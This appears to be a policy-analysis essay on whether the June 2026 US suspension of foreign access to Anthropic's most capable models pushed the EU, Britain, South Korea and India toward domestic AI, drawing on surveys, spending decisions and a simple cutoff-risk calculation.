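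The American government supports these sales while threatening Europe over its rules. A 2025 executive order promotes exports of complete packages of American hardware, cloud services and AI. A European government that buys "sovereign" products from an American company may also reduce its risk of retaliation somewhat, as South Korea and Japan may by using Nvidia chips in their projects.

### What the public thinks

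European politicians clearly believe that independence from American technology is popular, and some figures support that belief. In the Commission's consultation, 76% of the EU citizens who answered said public services should not be allowed to store citizens' data with cloud providers from outside the EU, and another 9% said it depended on the service or the data. And 85% reported low or very low trust in providers based outside the EU.

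But only 96 citizens filled in the questionnaire, so 76% is about 73 people. They also chose to answer a long official survey about cloud computing, which makes them very unusual. A random sample of 96 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but no such margin exists for a self-selected group, and real support could be far lower.

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This is weak evidence of how people feel about depending on foreign AI, because they can distrust Washington as a regulator and still want to use ChatGPT. In a 2025 survey by the German digital association Bitkom, more than three-quarters of about 600 companies thought Germany relied too heavily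 on American cloud providers. That addresses dependence more directly, but it covers businesses' views of cloud services, not voters' views of AI.

None of these results shows whether people would still be supportive if they had to pay more. A survey experiment could test this by telling half the respondents that a European service would cost, say, 20% more or perform worse. The size of the premium is in dispute. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised the Commission's assumption about how much more sovereign services would cost, and officials had to recalculate it. The Commission also concedes that citizens could face higher prices and that funding the programme might leave less public money for other spending.

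What customers buy gives some idea of how firmly they hold these opinions. In the consultation, 87% of respondents said the location of their data was a priority when they chose a cloud provider. Yet 48% of those who answered a question about AI computing said that only the very large providers could supply it, and 3% said that European providers could. European providers' share of the cloud market roughly halved in the five years to 2022. Most customers chose a cheaper or better product over independence, though some may have wanted a European service and found none that was good enough, or found it too expensive to switch.

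## The June 2026 suspension of American models as a test

A European company that buys an American AI service because it is cheaper or better depends on the US government continuing to allow the sale. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

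The stated reason for the suspension was cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its order, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it.

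Access returned in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported. Mythos 5 remained available only to selected organisations, most of them American at first. The department can still withdraw access whenever it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

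### Who sells American AI and who restricts it

Foreign customers lost access because of an American dispute they had no part in. The Trump administration generally wants foreigners to use American AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the world to adopt American models, chips and standards, and the Commerce Department runs a programme to export them in packages. American chip and cloud companies would earn money from every sale.

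Even the officials who promote exports disagree about sovereignty. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* contrasts two of these officials. In February 2026, White House science chief Michael Kratsios told governments at a summit in India that they could buy American technology and keep it under their own control. On 23 June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department called digital sovereignty a trap. He argued that most countries would spend a fortune copying last year's technology, and should instead invent new things within coalitions such as Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Both men want allies to build on American technology, but neither explained what would stop Washington from withdrawing it.

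Officials who favour restriction worry mainly about cyberattacks, and the law gives them a quick way to act. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to cut off all foreigners. Lutnick signed the June letter, and his department's export-control bureau helped write it. The Commerce Department therefore both promotes and restricts AI exports.

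Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls that the White House at first discussed only national security, and that he annoyed colleagues by raising the damage to American companies. The government later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards, but European distrust persisted. If officials also considered only security at first when weighing the 2026 order, the American export lobby may be better at shortening a cutoff than at preventing one. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Lutnick credited the reversal to Anthropic's work on the security risks and did not mention lost sales.

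Anthropic also had its own quarrel with the administration. The Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk in February, and President Trump called it a "radical left" and "woke" company, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). But the government also asked OpenAI that same month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported, so buying from both companies might not protect a foreign bank. A bank that fears restrictions on all American developers needs a supplier outside the United States.

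American policy could also make cutoffs less likely without any effort by foreign governments. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) describes an unofficial licensing system whose rules officials seemed to invent as they went along. He also cites a report that officials and leading developers were working on voluntary security standards. A company that met them could reasonably expect officials to leave it alone, which would reduce the cutoff risk for customers everywhere. Foreign governments have little say in this because Washington treats allies mainly as "export destinations", as CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) puts it.

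### A sudden rise in cutoff risk

The order comes close to a natural experiment, an event that changes a possible cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Unlike sanctions on a nuclear programme, the order was not a response to anything ministers in London or Seoul had done, so a later change in their policy can't have caused it.

The order affected every foreign country at once, which weakens the design because there is no unaffected country for comparison. Researchers can only compare a government's position before and after 12 June and estimate what it would have done without the order. They can partly make up for this by comparing groups within a country, since some companies had more to lose than others.

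Most companies had lost very little. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Shamir (2026), an analyst at RAND Europe, notes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model of comparable ability, stayed on sale, and that open models were only months behind. Shamir expected little short-term economic damage, except perhaps in cyber defence. The order mattered mostly because it showed what Washington was able and willing to do.

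Local hosting would not have protected foreign users from the suspension, because the order applied to people by nationality wherever they were. A German company would have lost access even if the model had run in a data centre in Frankfurt.

### Brussels asks to be a trusted partner

The European Commission first responded by asking for cooperation. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reports that on 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. That evening, at the G7 summit in Evian, several countries' representatives asked Lutnick about a scheme that would let "trusted partners" use the most advanced models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the partners could have been countries or individual companies,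 and that the talks produced no agreement.

The Commission then negotiated directly with the White House, as The Next Web (2026) reported on 25 June. The EU joined Pax Silica the same month. After the controls ended, the Commission was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix security flaws. The Commission's spokesperson insisted that European laws were not up for negotiation. Officials in Brussels sought more American technology and closer ties with Washington while still arguing for independence.

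Politicians outside the Commission put more emphasis on domestic models. In France, the centre, the conservative right and the far right all called for them as they prepared for the 2027 presidential election. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. Candidates could make such statements without committing to any spending. In *AI takes centre stage at G7*, Bertuzzi (2026) observes that European capitals remained far from agreeing on how much they would spend.

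One group of exporters that did speak up was Europe's video game developers, who sell worldwide and use AI in their work. *EGDF Calls on EU to Take Action* (Steininger, 2026) reports that within days their federation said the United States was no longer a reliable digital partner and asked the EU to act. The formula for exporters' interests would predict this response from an industry that relies heavily on software and has little to fear from tariffs on goods. Carmakers and machine builders were much quieter. But a single trade association is weak evidence, and asking the EU to defend digital sovereignty is a much smaller request than asking it to pay for a frontier model.

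The Commission proposed its cloud and AI law, the EU's main legal response, on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the order can't have prompted the proposal. The order may have influenced the stricter version that the European Parliament's negotiators presented in November, but they might well have asked for tougher rules anyway.

### Britain before and after the order

British politicians had worried before June that a foreign power could switch off technology the country relied on. In a March debate recorded in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the MP Martin Wrigley suggested defining sovereign technology as something that a foreign power could not switch off. A House of Commons committee had also called dependence on a few American providers a "clear vulnerability", as Bunn reported in *MPs warn Palantir’s role in public services is ‘unacceptable point of weakness’*.

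The government also announced its largest sum of money before the order. On 8 June, four days earlier, it published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, of which £400 million will buy AI chips, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) reports that the machine is due in 2030. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* places the plan after a warning from MPs about losing access to foreign technology, but the MPs did not publish that warning until 7 July.

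In their July report, the MPs said Britain could lose important technologies "at a whim" and asked for a plan to prevent it. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) links the warning to the American restrictions. The order had reportedly interrupted work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models.

Banks had a more practical complaint: few in Britain had Mythos, which they wanted because it is unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Those that had it were mainly the local arms of American banks. In mid-July, two weeks after the controls ended, large British lenders still had no date for getting access, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). This could leave British banks worse protected than their American competitors in London.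 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called on Washington to cooperate with other countries on the risks of frontier AI.

Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive whom the finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in banking, went further, saying Britain needed its own models and data centres. She also recommended closer relations with AI companies in France and China. Using a second foreign supplier would cost taxpayers much less than building a frontier model, and it might be enough for many banks.

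Banks that want Mythos and developers that want subsidies can both complain about dependence on America, but they need different remedies. If Washington gave British banks access, the banks would lose much of their reason to support a national model. Leicht expects the United States to use such offers against any joint project by its allies. He doubts that Britain would refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls.

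#### What Britain spent

Requests for money grew after the summer. Koopman's *'Resilience or reliance'* (2026) reported that in September technology executives asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to commit more than £20 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure. UKAI, which represents British AI companies, warned that the country could become a "vassal state", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Both appeals came from an industry that would receive much of the money.

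The autumn Budget provided £140 million for sovereign AI, less than 1% of what the executives had wanted and about an eighth of the hardware plan announced before the order. Of this, £60 million went to a state investment fund and £80 million to buying research and development from British companies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry association techUK, calls the sum modest by global standards. AI security received more than £415 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the Budget's new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits and model access, compared with the £80 million the government set aside for buying from British companies.

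Smaller commitments followed. In November the state fund and the British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a chip designer, in a funding round of more than £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, also took part. On 2 December the government awarded the first contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme, as the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced. One winner will help the armed forces run AI in the field and the other will try to make the state's computing cheaper, but neither contract pays for a frontier model.

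Even this limited shift may owe little to the order. Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer over the summer, had different priorities and might have announced much the same programme anyway. His advisers had been drafting a strategy to reduce dependence on large American technology companies. They also wanted more accountability for data centres and more help for workers, aims unrelated to losing access to Fable 5.

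### Lumen Sovereign and its backers

Lumen Sovereign looks at first like the best British evidence that companies with international business changed sides. Cosine, a London start-up that makes AI models for writing software, calls it Britain's first sovereign frontier model. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* lists 11 backers, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group and the arms maker BAE Systems. BAE sells more in the United States than in any other country, so it would have a lot to lose if Washington objected.

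But the companies had joined by 8 June, when Cosine announced the project at London Tech Week, so the order four days later can't have persuaded them. They may already have feared losing access, since Anthropic had kept Mythos from most British banks since April. Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, mentioned the risk of depending on foreign providers, but the backers' statements are mainly about keeping sensitive data under control. Defence companies and banks often can't send classified files or reports of suspected money laundering to an American data centre, even when access is reliable.

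The banks are also less international than the list suggests. Lloyds and NatWest do most of their business in Britain, while HSBC earns most of its profit in Asia. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* includes HSBC among the backers. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) does not, but its list may be incomplete. If HSBC did not sign, the project has no large international bank among its known backers.

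None of the backers appears to have taken much financial risk. They signed memoranda of understanding, which let them help design the model without obliging them to buy it. Cosine had raised only $8 million from investors. The decisive support is public computing time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, through the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, which chose Cosine in April. Pullen said access to the machine "enables the project, full stop", according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*.

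The funding also makes it doubtful that Lumen will be a frontier model. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, which Cosine shares with other users, while South Korea plans to buy 10,000 of a much newer type for one project. A specialised model could still be valuable to a bank that can't use foreign services for some of its work. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* shows that Cosine was still developing Lumen in late October, with deployment due by the end of the year.

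Vodafone's business division is more likely to have changed its mind, because it joined on 22 July, after the order. Its stated reason was again protecting sensitive data, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. But Vodafone also sells cloud and security services and will work with Cosine on possible commercial uses, so it may have joined to find customers.

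Starling Bank is spending its own money. In October it was preparing to train a model on more than 15 billion anonymised transactions in the data centres of Civo, a British cloud company. The Paypers' *Starling, NVIDIA build AI model on UK sovereign cloud* connects the decision to a July government plan, which Rees helped to write, that warned banks about relying on a few global providers. The model runs on Nvidia chips, and it would not replace Mythos or Fable because it will detect fraud and give customers advice. Starling is also a poor example of an exporter because its main customers are in Britain.

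Lumen Sovereign is not evidence that exporters changed sides. There is no record that its backers had opposed a national model, and they joined before the event that might have changed their minds. Because taxpayers pay most of the cost, the backers also had little reason to object.

### South Korea and India

Several South Korean companies and government agencies that had only just joined Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos because of the order, according to Shin (2026), in *US export controls on Mythos*. The science ministry said on 15 June that it was checking the facts and discussing a response. SK Telecom, which owned shares in Anthropic and was competing to build a Korean model, said it was monitoring the situation and talking to Anthropic, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*.

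South Korean experts called for a domestic foundation model and for the government to use the country's place in the chip supply chain to bargain for access to American models, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026). The memory makers Samsung and SK hynix would have to risk their own sales to help secure those models for the rest of the country.

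In practice South Korea moved closer to Anthropic. The company opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, while both models were still disabled, and presented the internet company Naver and the games company Nexon as partners, according to Yoo's *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* (2026). The next day the science ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity, OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* (2026) reported. Nexon and Europe's games developers reacted in opposite ways within a week. Anthropic had presumably arranged these partnerships before the order, but neither the ministry nor the companies thought the cutoff serious enough to postpone them.

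South Korea later committed far more money to a frontier model than Britain did, but officials had drafted that project before the order.

India should have been the most informative of the four cases, because its outsourcing companies use American models to serve clients abroad and would lose heavily in a long cutoff. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. But there is little public evidence that these companies asked Delhi for an exemption or a domestic model after 12 June. India had joined Pax Silica in February, which gave it a private channel to Washington that it may have used to make its case. The companies may also have seen no need to react, because Anthropic's other models kept working.

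| Place | Who sought access or cooperation | Who wanted domestic AI | Money or law by December 2026 | What came before the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission | French presidential hopefuls, games developers | Stricter draft of the cloud law, not yet adopted | Cloud law proposed on 3 June |
| United Kingdom | Banks, governor of the Bank of England | MPs, AI companies, a government adviser on banking | £140 million for sovereign AI | £1.1 billion hardware plan of 8 June |
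| South Korea | Science ministry, through an agreement with Anthropic | Technology experts | 4.7 trillion won planned for a frontier project | First budget draft of 29 May |
| India | Little public evidence | Little public evidence | Nothing clearly linked to the order | IndiaAI Mission of 2024 |

### How much a short cutoff changes the calculation

The order showed exporters that Washington would cut off allies without warning, but also that it might restore access within weeks.

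The first made a future cutoff seem more likely. If *h* is the chance of a cutoff in any one year, the risk over a programme that lasts *n* years is

q = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

In the earlier example with invented figures, exporters broke even when the five-year risk was 10%. Suppose that before June they put the yearly risk at 2%, or 9.6% over five years. They would then narrowly oppose a national model. If the order persuaded them that the yearly risk was 5%, the five-year risk would rise to 22.6% and they would expect to gain about $2.5 billion from the programme. A small change in how exporters judge Washington could therefore turn mild opponents into supporters.

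The second piece of information reduces the expected loss. The example assumed that a cutoff would cost exporters $40 billion. If that is the cost of a full year without access, and losses build up evenly, an 18-day cutoff costs about $2 billion. A domestic model that covers half of the loss would save exporters $1 billion, while expected retaliation and taxes would still cost them $2 billion. They should then oppose the programme even if they are certain that one such cutoff will happen, because they would need to expect about two to break even. Losses may not build up evenly, since the first days are probably the worst for a company with no second supplier ready, but arranging a second supplier would be cheaper than building a domestic model.

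British banks waiting for Mythos were without it for much longer than 18 days. That longer gap would give a domestic model more time to prove useful to them, but a weaker model is a poor substitute in cyber defence. The banks made the most sensible request, which was for access to the American model.

Other companies could turn to open models. Kahn found that even American businesses were discussing this after the order. The best of these models are Chinese, and GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes that Washington may restrict their use by American companies. An exporter with a large American subsidiary might then need one model at home and another in the United States, which would give it a commercial reason to want a good open model from outside China. A French or South Korean model would meet that need as well as one from its own country.
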